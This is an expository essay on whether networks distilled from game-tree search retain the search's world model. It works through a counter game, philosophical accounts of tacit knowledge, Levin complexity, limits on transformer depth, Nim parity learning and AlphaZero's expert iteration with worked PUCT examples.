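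Next, the players restore the original goal but allow up to 4 counters per turn. The engineer adds 4 to the look-ahead player's set of allowed moves. A player who moves from a pile of 10 now loses to a good opponent, who can always leave 5. The look-ahead player finds no winning move and takes 1, while the others take 2. They all lose, so a tester who looked only at results from 10 would see no difference. With a pile of 8, the results differ because the look-ahead player wins by taking 3 and leaving 5, while the others take 1 and leave 7, which lets the opponent win by taking 2.

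| Player | Pile 21, original game | Pile 10, last taker loses | Pile 10, up to 4 allowed | Pile 8, up to 4 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | no entry | takes 2, wrong | takes 2, already lost | takes 1, wrong |
| Remainder | takes 1, right | takes 2, wrong | takes 2, already lost | takes 1, wrong |
| Look-ahead, edited | takes 1, right | takes 1, right | takes 1, already lost | takes 3, right |

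With up to 4 allowed, 16 of the 20 piles have a winning move. The table and remainder players still make it from four of them (1, 2, 3 and 16), because the old move happens to be right in the new game. A revaluation test therefore has to use positions where the old and new answers differ.

Somebody had to edit the look-ahead player for the new game, and somebody could have edited the other players too, so one could object that this comparison is unfair. For the reversed goal, it would be enough to rewrite 15 entries in the table, or to have the remainder player subtract 1 from the pile before it divides. But the engineer has to solve the new game before she can make either of those edits, while she only has to know the new rules to edit the look-ahead player.

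The revaluation criterion fits the knowledge level, which Newell (1980) proposed in *The Knowledge Level* as a way to predict a system's behavior from its knowledge and goals. If the goal changes and the knowledge stays the same, the prediction changes too. Dietterich calls a system predictable at the knowledge level if this method works for it. Someone who assumes the table player knows the rules and wants to win will predict its moves correctly on all 20 piles. If she then assumes it wants to avoid taking the last counter, she will predict that it takes 1 from a pile of 10, but it still takes 2.

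She could defend her description by saying that the table player still has its old goal, since there is no way to give it a new one. The revaluation criterion therefore makes sense only with an account of how to tell a system about the change.

Passing such a test also doesn't prove that a system contains the rules. A larger table could have 160 entries, one for each combination of a pile from 1 to 20, one of the two goals, and a limit from 1 to 4 counters per turn. If an engineer sets the goal and the limit on two dials, this table passes both of the tests above that changed the goal or the limit, even though it contains only moves. Block's machine could do the same in conversation, because its programmers would have prepared replies to someone who proposes to reverse the goal. The table fails only when a tester asks about something its makers didn't anticipate, such as a game in which players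 may take 1, 3 or 4 counters but not 2. A revaluation test is therefore stronger evidence when training is unlikely to have covered the change.

Failing doesn't settle the matter either. In the studies that Dasgupta and colleagues tried to explain, people had usually just read the base rate that they then neglected. Evans himself thought that a speaker can use her tacit grasp of her language only to talk and to understand others, and that it can't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones. He concluded that whatever inside her corresponds to the grammar isn't a belief and that one has to find it by other means, rather than that there is nothing to find.

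### Same causal structure

Evans (1981) proposed one such means. He imagined a language of only 100 sentences, each made from one of ten names and one of ten predicates. One name refers to John and another to Harry, one predicate means "is bald" and another "is happy". Three theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences:

- T1 lists the meanings of the 100 sentences separately.
- T2 has an axiom for each name, an axiom for each predicate and a general principle for combining them.
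- T3 has only the 20 axioms, because each predicate's axiom also states how that predicate combines with a name.

Evans suggested that knowing one of these theories tacitly means having a disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker who fits T1 has 100 separate dispositions, while one who fits T2 has 20 that combine. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this view, the axioms describe how speakers are disposed to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and speakers don't have to believe the axioms.

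These two speakers would give the same answers if asked what the sentences mean, but they would learn and forget differently. Suppose both know all the predicates and then hear a sentence with a new name in it. Once the speaker with combining dispositions has worked out whom the name refers to, she understands all ten sentences that contain it. The other speaker has learned only one sentence and must still learn the other nine. If an injury destroys the first speaker's grasp of "bald", she loses ten sentences at once, whereas the second speaker could lose "John is bald" and keep "Harry is bald".

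These patterns do not separate T2 from T3, so Martin Davies (1987) added patterns of revision. Suppose the community decides that every sentence will now mean the negation of what it used to mean. A speaker who fits T2 can change all 100 meanings by revising her combining principle, while a speaker who fits T3 has to make ten revisions, one for each predicate.

The same approach works on the players of the counter game. If a fault erases the table player's entry for 10, that player's other 19 moves stay the same. If a fault deletes the 2 from the look-ahead player's allowed moves, 10 of its 20 moves change, because every pile's status depends on the same set of allowed moves. An observer who saw only the moves before and after the damage could make a good guess at which player had the table.

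Davies also described a case that causes trouble for the causal criterion. A speaker has T1 in her head as a list of all 100 meanings, stored in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The memory cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive, and the supply lines follow the rows and columns. When one line fails, she forgets every sentence about John, or every sentence about baldness, as someone who fits T2 would, although she has only a list. Davies thought the trouble was that the supply lines aren't sensitive to the information in the cells, so he turned to revision, which seems more closely tied to content. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the worry that someone could invent a similar case for revision. It concludes that tacit knowledge in this sense isn't really knowledge, since the speaker may have no grasp of the concepts in the theory.

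A second difficulty is how much detail to compare. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four nearly independent levels for describing a nervous system: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, and the hardware. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, merged the middle two into one level, representation and algorithm, leaving three. The three players perform the same computation on piles 1 to 20, but each uses a different algorithm. The original searching program uses yet another algorithm, since it visits 600 positions from a pile of 10, while the look-ahead player works out the status of 10 piles.

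Defenders of the fixed-model reading allow inference to change, so they can't accept a causal criterion that counts every change of algorithm as a change of model. They need one that compares only the part of the causal structure that carries the model. That part is easy enough to find in the look-ahead player and the searching program, because both store the allowed moves and the winning condition separately from the steps that use them. For a trained network, someone would first have to find the part that carries the model, which is what the criterion was supposed to help with. Block's argument doesn't help here, because he claims only that at least one kind of processing, look-up, can't produce intelligent behaviour. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks.

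How a system acquired its abilities can also mislead us about how it works now. Some philosophers argue that a child learns a language by testing hypotheses about its grammar, and must therefore know a good deal of grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this knowledge could be like training wheels, which the rider needs at first and later removes. Search may have played the same part in training a policy network. The network learned from moves that search produced, but this doesn't show that the finished network still uses anything like search, or the rules that search used.

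### A model that an observer can read

Speakers usually can't state the rules of their grammar, so the simplest way to find out what they know, asking them, usually fails. Thomas Nagel suggested showing them an accurate rule instead. If they recognise it from the inside, as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a motive he had denied, there is good reason to say they already knew it. Stephen Stich doubted that this would work for most rules of grammar, because they are too abstract and technical.

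Even when it does work, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it may not tell us much about ordinary speech. Interviewing a cyclist before a race could establish that he knows a lot about the mechanics of his bicycle, but not that he uses that knowledge while he rides. This is why the read-out criterion also requires the output to depend on the representation. If somebody glued a rule sheet to the table player, an observer could read the rules there, but crossing one out wouldn't change any of the player's moves.

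The look-ahead player meets both requirements. An observer can find the set {1, 2, 3} inside it, and if she adds a 4, its moves change exactly as the new rule requires.

It is less obvious what makes a pattern inside a system represent a game at all. *Literal Perceptual Inference* defends one answer for theories of perception, which is that the system works like a map. Its internal states stand for situations because they occupy the same place in the system's structure as the situations do in the world. In the look-ahead player, for example, the status of 10 depends on those of 9, 8 and 7, the piles a player can reach from 10. The theories the paper discusses pair a *generative model* of how sensory input arises with a recognition model that inverts it, much like the decoder and encoder described earlier. A policy network is closer to a recognition model, and it may be accurate without having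 the structure of a map.

The remainder player is a harder case than it first appears. It contains the number 4, one more than the largest number of counters a player may take. An observer who knows this can work out the limit by inspecting the player. If she changes the 4 to a 5, the player plays perfectly from every pile in the game where the limit is 4. The player therefore seems to contain a readable representation of the move rule, one that its output depends on.

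But it represents very little of that rule. If players may take 1, 3 or 4 counters, the losing piles are 2, 7, 9, 14 and so on. These aren't the multiples of any number, so the remainder player can't adapt by changing its divisor, whereas the look-ahead player only needs the new set of moves. The remainder player has a number that tracks the limit as long as every smaller move is also legal. Whether that is a small part of the old model or only a useful coincidence depends on how much of the game one expects a representation to cover.

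An engineer could also build a look-ahead player without a stored set of moves. She gives each pile from 0 to 20 its own unit and wires each unit to the units for the piles one, two and three counters smaller, which takes 57 wires. An observer can still discover the move rule by tracing the wires. But to allow a move of four counters, the engineer has to add 17 wires, one for each pile from 4 to 20. The wired player differs from the original look-ahead player much as T3 differs from T2, because it has no single place where the rule is written.

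If the read-out criterion requires one item that an engineer can edit, the wired player fails. If a structural match is enough, it passes, since its wires correspond one by one to the legal moves. Requiring only a structural match seems better, because a person who plays by picturing each possible pile in turn knows how the game works, whether or not she has stored the rule as a sentence. *Literal Perceptual Inference* similarly holds that a mental transition can count as an inference if it reliably conforms to a rational pattern, even if the thinker hasn't stored that pattern as a rule.

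### Different verdicts on the same players

The answers below are to the question of whether each player embodies the same model as the original searching program.

| Criterion | Table player | Remainder player | Look-ahead player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, piles 1 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output, pile 21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Causal | No | No | Yes, if differences in the order and number of steps don't count |
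| Read-out | No | At most in part | Yes |

"The same model" therefore has no clear meaning without a stated criterion, and the choice of criterion can decide the dispute about distillation before anyone examines a network. The fixed-model reading is close to true by definition under the output criterion, because developers train the network until its outputs match the search's, but close to false by definition under a strict causal criterion, because the network doesn't go through the steps of the search. Under the revaluation and read-out criteria, the answer depends more on experiments. This doesn't establish whether any of the four criteria is the right one.

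Trained networks may also be less uniform than these players. The look-ahead player uses the same set of moves on every pile, so an edit to that set applies to every pile. A chess network could depend on something like the rules in simple endgames and on memorised patterns in crowded middlegames. It would then pass a revaluation test in some positions and fail it in others, so even with a stated criterion, we could judge whether it embodies the same model as another system only for a particular set of positions.

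## In what sense a distilled network is simpler

A system can be simple in at least three ways. It can have a short description, need little computation for each answer, or need few steps that must be done one after another. A distilled network seems simpler than the search program that trained it because it turns a position into a move in one pass, but even in the counter game, which player is simpler depends on the measure. The table below shows what each player needs to choose a move from a pile of 21, assuming the stored list goes that far.

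| Player | Description | Total work | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | short program | 489,396 positions | about 42 |
| Look-ahead player | short program | 21 piles | 21 |
| Stored list | 21 entries | one look-up | 1 |
| Remainder rule | short program | one division | 1 |

The search needs few rounds for the amount of work it does because many computers could share the work. No game from 21 counters lasts more than 21 moves, so with enough computers, the program could examine all the positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on for 21 rounds, then pass the results back up in another 21. Adding more computers beyond that wouldn't make it faster.

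### Length and time in one measure

A programmer can write the rules of chess and a basic search in a few pages of code. In principle that program plays perfectly, but nobody could wait for it to reach the end of the game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is at the other extreme. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, examined a version whose network had 30 blocks of layers with 384 filters each. If every block has two layers of 3×3 filters, as AlphaZero's do, that comes to about 80 million weights. By description length, then, replacing the short program with a network makes the system far more complex. (AlphaZero's own search already uses a network to decide which moves to try. Taking the search away from that program does shorten the description, but only by the few pages.)

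Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, combines length and time in a single number. The Levin complexity of an output *x* is

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of |*p*| + log *t*(*p*),

where *p* ranges over the programs that output *x*, |*p*| is the length of the program and *t*(*p*) is its running time. Levin uses natural logarithms. If we measure length in bits and take logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs the same as one more bit of program. He states that a program which tries candidate solutions in order of increasing *Kt* solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

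In the counter game, a stored list needs two bits per pile to distinguish the moves 1, 2 and 3 from "no winning move", so piles up to 21 take 42 bits. The search stores no moves, and examining its 489,396 positions adds only about 19 bits under Levin's measure. By that measure, the slow search is therefore simpler than the fast list if we ignore the short fixed part of each program, and the remainder rule is simpler than both.

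At 16 bits per weight, Leela's chess network takes up about 1.3 billion bits, whereas making a search a million times longer adds only 20 bits to Levin's measure. So the large, fast network usually counts as more complex by this measure too. Because the measure uses the logarithm of running time, it gives time less weight than someone waiting for a move would.

The program that produced the weights is also a much shorter description of them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex. The largest had 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, or more than 7 million weights, and training took up to about 10¹⁷ operations. If the random numbers came from a short seed, someone with the code could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights. The network's Levin complexity is then at most the length of the code and the seed, plus about 57 bits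 for the running time.

Levin also proves that processing one object can't increase the information it carries about another. In this sense, self-play adds nothing to what the rules, the training code and the seed already contained, much as Dietterich held that LEX as a whole gained no knowledge. But this notion of information doesn't account for the time needed to extract it, and networks are trained to save that time.

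### An argument from perfect play

Perhaps a network this fast can't contain the search at all. One argument for this comes from complexity theory:

1. Perfect play in chess on an *n* × *n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*.
2. One pass through a network takes time roughly proportional to the network's size.
3. The networks people can build grow much more slowly than exponentially with *n*.
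4. So on large enough boards, no such network plays perfectly, and none contains a search that does.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved the claim about time in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*. They left out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without progress, so games can become extremely long. The web page *Complexity of Large Variants* describes this generalised chess as EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be. The number of possible moves would not have proved that the game is this hard. Fraenkel later pointed out that Nim, a simple game played with heaps of counters, can have more moves than chess and yet have a very easy winning strategy.

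The theorem covers only a single algorithm that works for every board size. Developers could still train a separate network for each size, spend exponential time on the training and store the results in the weights. Selman and Kautz, and also Cadoli and Donini, studied whether this kind of preparation helps in knowledge compilation, of which the clinic's circuit was a small example. Some knowledge bases have no compact compiled form, however long the compilation takes, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of problems, each apparently harder than the one below it. If it collapsed, all the classes above some level would be the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. Chess on growing boards is at least as hard as the problems in those proofs, so compact networks couldn't play it perfectly either, unless the hierarchy collapses.

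The argument therefore seems right about perfect play on ever larger boards, but distillation involves neither. A chess board is 8 × 8, so there is a finite table with the best move in every position. Nobody could build that table, but the theorems don't rule out something smaller that does the same job. The teacher is also a search with a fixed budget, so the student only has to match its imperfect play, which may be much easier than playing perfectly.

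### Steps in sequence

A better argument compares how many layers information can pass through before the teacher and the distilled network choose a move. Suppose the teacher's search runs a 15-layer network 800 times. The program uses the results so far to choose which position to evaluate next, so most evaluations have to wait for earlier ones. Information can therefore pass through up to 800 × 15 = 12,000 layers before the program moves, compared with 15 in the distilled network. The real number for the search is lower if the program evaluates several positions at once.

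The network therefore can't go through the steps of the search one after another. It could do some of them in parallel, but only if its layers are wide enough. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead this way would take a separate group of neurons for each of 27,000 lines of play. A network without that width has to choose its move by a different method.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of limit in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all parts of the input at once. It can gain steps by writing a chain of thought, because everything it writes becomes input for its next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for different numbers of written steps. They took the limit for direct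 answers from earlier work.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a program can solve with about log *n* memory |
| Proportional to *n* | At least everything that a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

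TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on.

For example, suppose five different cups stand in a row and are rearranged by a long list of swaps. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can keep track of them. So can a transformer that writes down the order after every swap, however long the list. If the transformer has to answer without writing anything down first, no choice of weights works for lists of every length, provided that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, which is a standard but unproven conjecture.

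The results also depend on an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let its numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input length plus the number of steps. To prove what written steps make possible, they also assume simplified attention and slightly generalised normalisation, though the limits hold without these. Li and colleagues (2024) assumed finite precision instead. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports their finding that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. The limit on direct answers also holds under more than one set of assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

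Like the theorem about chess, these theorems are about inputs of growing length, while a chess board always has 64 squares. They therefore don't show that it takes more than 15 layers to reproduce the moves of an 800-evaluation search. But with only 15 layers, the network can't be running its teacher's search step by step.

The network's fixed depth limits the inference procedure but may not limit the world model. Working out the legal moves in one position takes few successive steps, because a program can check every piece at once. Fifteen layers are probably enough to apply the rules of chess and look ahead a little. The fixed-model reading only requires that the network keep the old model and use a procedure that takes less computation, so the depth argument doesn't refute it.

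Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, does the reverse of distillation by allowing many steps to get a very short description. Wei arranges the products of the numbers' individual binary digits in a grid. A network with only 321 adjustable parameters then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours until nothing changes. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly up to 4,096 bits, where it needed 4,106 rounds. Transformers and other networks also learned the single update perfectly, but gave wrong answers when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei trained all the networks on correct single updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network could find this rule from finished products alone.

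### The price of search in training

How much search one pass can replace in practice has to be measured by experiment. Jones trained about 200 Hex networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, choosing every training move with a 64-node search tree. He then had the networks play with trees ranging from 1 node to 512. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so the network plays essentially without search.

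On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold reduction in compute during play, down to a single-node search. At that rate, the raw network could replace a 64-node search by a network of the same size if it were trained with about 34 times as much compute. This surprised Jones, who had expected improvements to take much less compute during play than in training. He suggests that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices across all positions.

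Jones's best agents, using a 64-node search, played about as well as MoHex, which plays perfectly on this board, so the trade-off applies to strong players as well. But Jones measured strength by the results of games, and two equally strong players can still prefer different moves, as Anthony and colleagues found with their Hex network. The extra training compute also came partly from using deeper and wider networks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar relationship between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

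### Nim, where the short rule is hard to learn

Jones's smooth trade-off breaks down in Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning move, write the heaps in binary and count the ones in each column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
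| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A player wins by leaving an even number of ones in every column. Here, taking the whole heap of 9 does this. If all the columns are already even, every move loses against good play. A count's *parity* is whether it is odd or even, and changing any one heap can reverse it.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the value network eventually distinguished winning positions from losing ones 90% of the time. Its accuracy was a little over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. The seven-heap policy network chose correct moves barely more often than a random player. The programs' ratings against their own earlier versions still rose, although the seven-heap program stopped improving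 after about 420 training rounds.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best result from the starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave the right move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9, which loses. The winning move is to take 7. A search guided by this network failed to find that move in more than 4 million simulations, even though the five-heap game has only 3,840 positions. Removing the search can't have caused this error, because the error also occurred with the search.

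In a chess endgame that Zhou and Riis set up to imitate two small Nim heaps, Leela needed search to choose the winning move. Its policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the search corrected this after three evaluations.

Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity, and two control experiments partly support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the five-heap networks with look-up tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the value table did little better than the value network. In the second, they changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer matters, since the best move is always to take one counter, and the network learned the game within ten rounds of training.

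The networks that failed were LSTMs, which read their input one item at a time and update a running state. They had enough sequential steps to keep track of parity, but training didn't find the right weights. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't test every architecture and setting, and that an LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, although order doesn't matter in Nim.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, asks what a shallow network could represent with the best possible weights. He considers networks with a fixed number of layers whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range. Such networks belong to AC⁰, a class of circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates. A classical theorem shows that these circuits can't compute parity for inputs of every size. Perfect Nim play requires computing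 parity, so no network of this kind can play perfectly on all boards.

Riis then shows ways around the limit. One is to process the heaps one after another and keep a running record, which takes 2*N* + 2 updates per move for *N* heaps. Another is to give the network the previous board as well. Suppose every column of that board was even, and the opponent then reduced a heap from 6 (110) to 3 (011). The fours and ones columns must now be odd, and the network can compute this from the one heap that changed. In experiments with 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network given both boards learned to make the columns even again, while one given only the current board had low accuracy.

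As Riis says, his theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks. Circuits in TC⁰ can compute parity, so the limit on transformers doesn't rule out a perfect Nim player with a fixed number of layers. This doesn't show that training would find one, though extra guidance may help. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports a game of Chomp, another game in which both players have the same moves, played by a program trained with an additional signal. On a 10 × 11 board, the program made a winning move at all 12 turns where one existed, though this is only one game.

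### Exactness, coverage or size

Removing the sequential steps sometimes loses nothing. In the counter game, the remainder rule gives the same winning moves as the search for every pile, and its description is just as short. But this works only if such a shortcut exists and training finds it. Otherwise the network will be inexact, cover only some cases, or be unmanageably large.

In Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each, a stored table would give the exact answer for every position, but it would need 16²⁰ entries, or about 10²⁴. Riis's network with two boards is small and can be exact, but it covers only positions where every column was even on the previous board. Zhou and Riis's six-heap value network is also small and gives an answer for any position, but it is wrong more than a third of the time.

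Chess networks are harder to classify because nobody has a list of perfect moves to compare them with. They are large and inexact in at least some positions. It is difficult to measure how much coverage they have lost from ordinary games, since a strong network can steer play towards positions it handles well.

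## Expert iteration in AlphaZero: what changes and what stays fixed

AlphaZero distils search into its network repeatedly, in a loop called *expert iteration*. A search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would alone, the network trains on those moves, and the improved network guides the next search. Both the teacher (the search) and the student (the network) change in every round, so it isn't obvious which part of the program should count as the model that distillation keeps or replaces.

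### One round, step by step

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind later generalised into AlphaZero, is the clearest example of the loop. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it a single network that serves as both policy and value network. For any position, the network returns a probability *P*(*a*) for each move *a* and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win). Its weights start random.

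To choose a move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of continuations through many trials called simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its training games. Each one has three steps:

1. From the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It runs the network once on that position and stores the move probabilities and the value.
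3. It goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it and updates each move's average value.

Researchers call the rule for the selection score PUCT:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move *a*. *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to that move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and *c* is a constant. A move's score is therefore its average value so far plus a bonus, which is largest for moves that have high probability under the network and few visits. The bonus dominates early in the search, so the network's probabilities determine which moves are explored, but the average values matter more later.

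Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations with *c* = 1.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Score | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.286 | 0.596 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.039 | 0.599 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.167 | 0.597 | 0.05 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the search found better continuations after B, so B received most of the visits. The three scores are almost equal because the search always visits the move with the highest score next, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. The next simulation goes to B.

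The last column is the *visit-count target*. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves in proportion to their visits, and after that it plays the most visited one. At the end of the game it gives each position a label *z*, which is 1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Writing π for the visit-count target, training adjusts the weights to reduce

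(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *P*(*a*),

along with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term is the error in the value. If *v* was 0.2, it is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The sum is the *cross-entropy* between the target and the network's probabilities, which in the example is 1.12 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The target's own spread accounts for 0.69 nats of this, and no amount of training can remove it. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prior:

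0.20 ln(0.20/0.6) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.43.

If training could adjust the network's raw outputs for this position alone, one gradient step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.416, 0.486 and 0.098, making B the most probable move and reducing the divergence to 0.15. In practice, all positions share the same weights, so learning to prefer B here also changes the network's moves in other positions. This lets the network respond sensibly to positions that no search has examined, but it can also spread mistakes from one position to others.

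AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per round with its best network so far, while training continued on positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 trial games. The first full run produced 4.9 million games in about three days.

### What the visit counts approximate

The PUCT formula was a practical invention, and it isn't obvious why the number of times a program looked at a move should tell a network how often to play it. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an explanation. Hold the average values *Q* fixed and look for the probabilities *y* that maximise

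Σ *Q*(*a*) · *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(*P*‖*y*), where λ = *c*√*N* / (*k* + *N*)

and *k* is the number of legal moves. The sum rewards probabilities that favour good moves, and the divergence penalises them for straying from the network's prior. The exact solution is *y*(*a*) = λ*P*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues proved that each new visit goes to a move whose share of visits is no larger than its share in this solution, so the visit counts keep moving towards it.

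In the example, the solution is 0.201, 0.741 and 0.057. If we add one extra visit to each move, as the proof does for convenience, the visit shares are 0.204, 0.738 and 0.058. As λ shrinks with more simulations, the prior matters less:

| Simulations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

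(The table keeps the average values from the example, whereas a real search would go on revising them.)

The visit-count target is therefore a compromise between the search results and the network's prior policy, so the network trains partly on its own earlier output. The game's rules don't appear in the formula. They affect the target only through the average values, which the search computed from positions it generated using those rules.

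Grill and colleagues also point out weaknesses of visit counts. If a simulation finds a strong continuation late, the counts reflect it only after many more simulations. A short search may never try some moves at all, so it can't improve the probabilities the network assigns to them. They replaced the counts with the exact solution, and their version reliably outperformed the original, especially when the program could run only a few simulations per move.

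### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony and colleagues, who trained the Hex network discussed earlier, named expert iteration and developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They compare the loop to the way a person studies positions carefully, develops better intuitions and then uses them to study further.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" also compared two training targets for the apprentice. One network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the full distribution of visit counts. The two networks mispredicted the search's move about equally often, but the one trained on visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so the visit-count target penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them.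 Training can therefore focus on positions where the choice matters.

Once the apprentice was put back into the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, even though running the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. As the loop continued, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a specialised Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

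Without feedback from the network to the search, the search limits how strong the network can become. Anthony and colleagues report that an earlier project on Atari games trained a network on 800,000 moves from a fixed search, and the network played much worse than the search. If a later network beats an earlier search, it can't simply be a copy of that search that takes less compute to run.

### The rules, the values and the whole program

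If the rules of the game are the world model, expert iteration never changes it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) identifies three places where the search in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero uses the rules: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Ordinary code does all three, and training doesn't change it. AlphaGo Zero's network started with no knowledge of Go, as Google DeepMind (2017) says, but the code around the network contained the complete rules from the first game.

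The fixed-model reading is right about the rules while the search runs. The program uses the same *M* in every round, and training changes only *I*, by changing which moves the search tries and how it evaluates the positions where it stops. But a raw network doesn't run the code for the rules. At most, it receives a list of legal moves from outside, so we can't infer what its weights contain from the rules staying fixed during training.

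If the value estimates are part of the world model, the world model changes in every round. The quantity being estimated also changes during training, because AlphaGo Zero learns its values from games against itself. Each value is a prediction of who will win if the current program plays both sides. In an endgame that is theoretically won but difficult to finish, an early version of the program often fails to win, so a value near 0 is correct for that version. For a later version that always wins, the correct value is 1, although the rules of the game are the same.

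Each AlphaZero search in effect runs on a model made of the rules plus the network's values, and the next round replaces the values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program accepts the network's value without checking it. One could object that values are conclusions and don't belong in a world model at all, because the rules in principle determine who wins from any position under perfect play, and a value only estimates the answer. This is reasonable for training as a whole, but within a single search the values serve as premises.

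The search and network together are even harder to describe as one fixed model with inference that takes less compute. Suppose a program plays the original counter game by looking one move ahead and then using a stored value for each pile. At first, the stored values show only that a player facing an empty table has lost. After each round, training copies the program's search results perfectly.

| Round | New results |
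|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 are winning |
| 2 | 4 is losing |
| 3 | 5, 6 and 7 are winning |
| 4 | 8 is losing |
| 5 | 9, 10 and 11 are winning |

In round 5, the search from 10 evaluates three piles (9, 8 and 7) and takes 2, the same move that the full search found after visiting 600 positions. The rules, the search code and the amount of computation per search are the same as in round 1, but the result now depends on what happens five moves later, because the stored values contain the results of earlier searches. The loop uses the computation saved by distillation to look further ahead.

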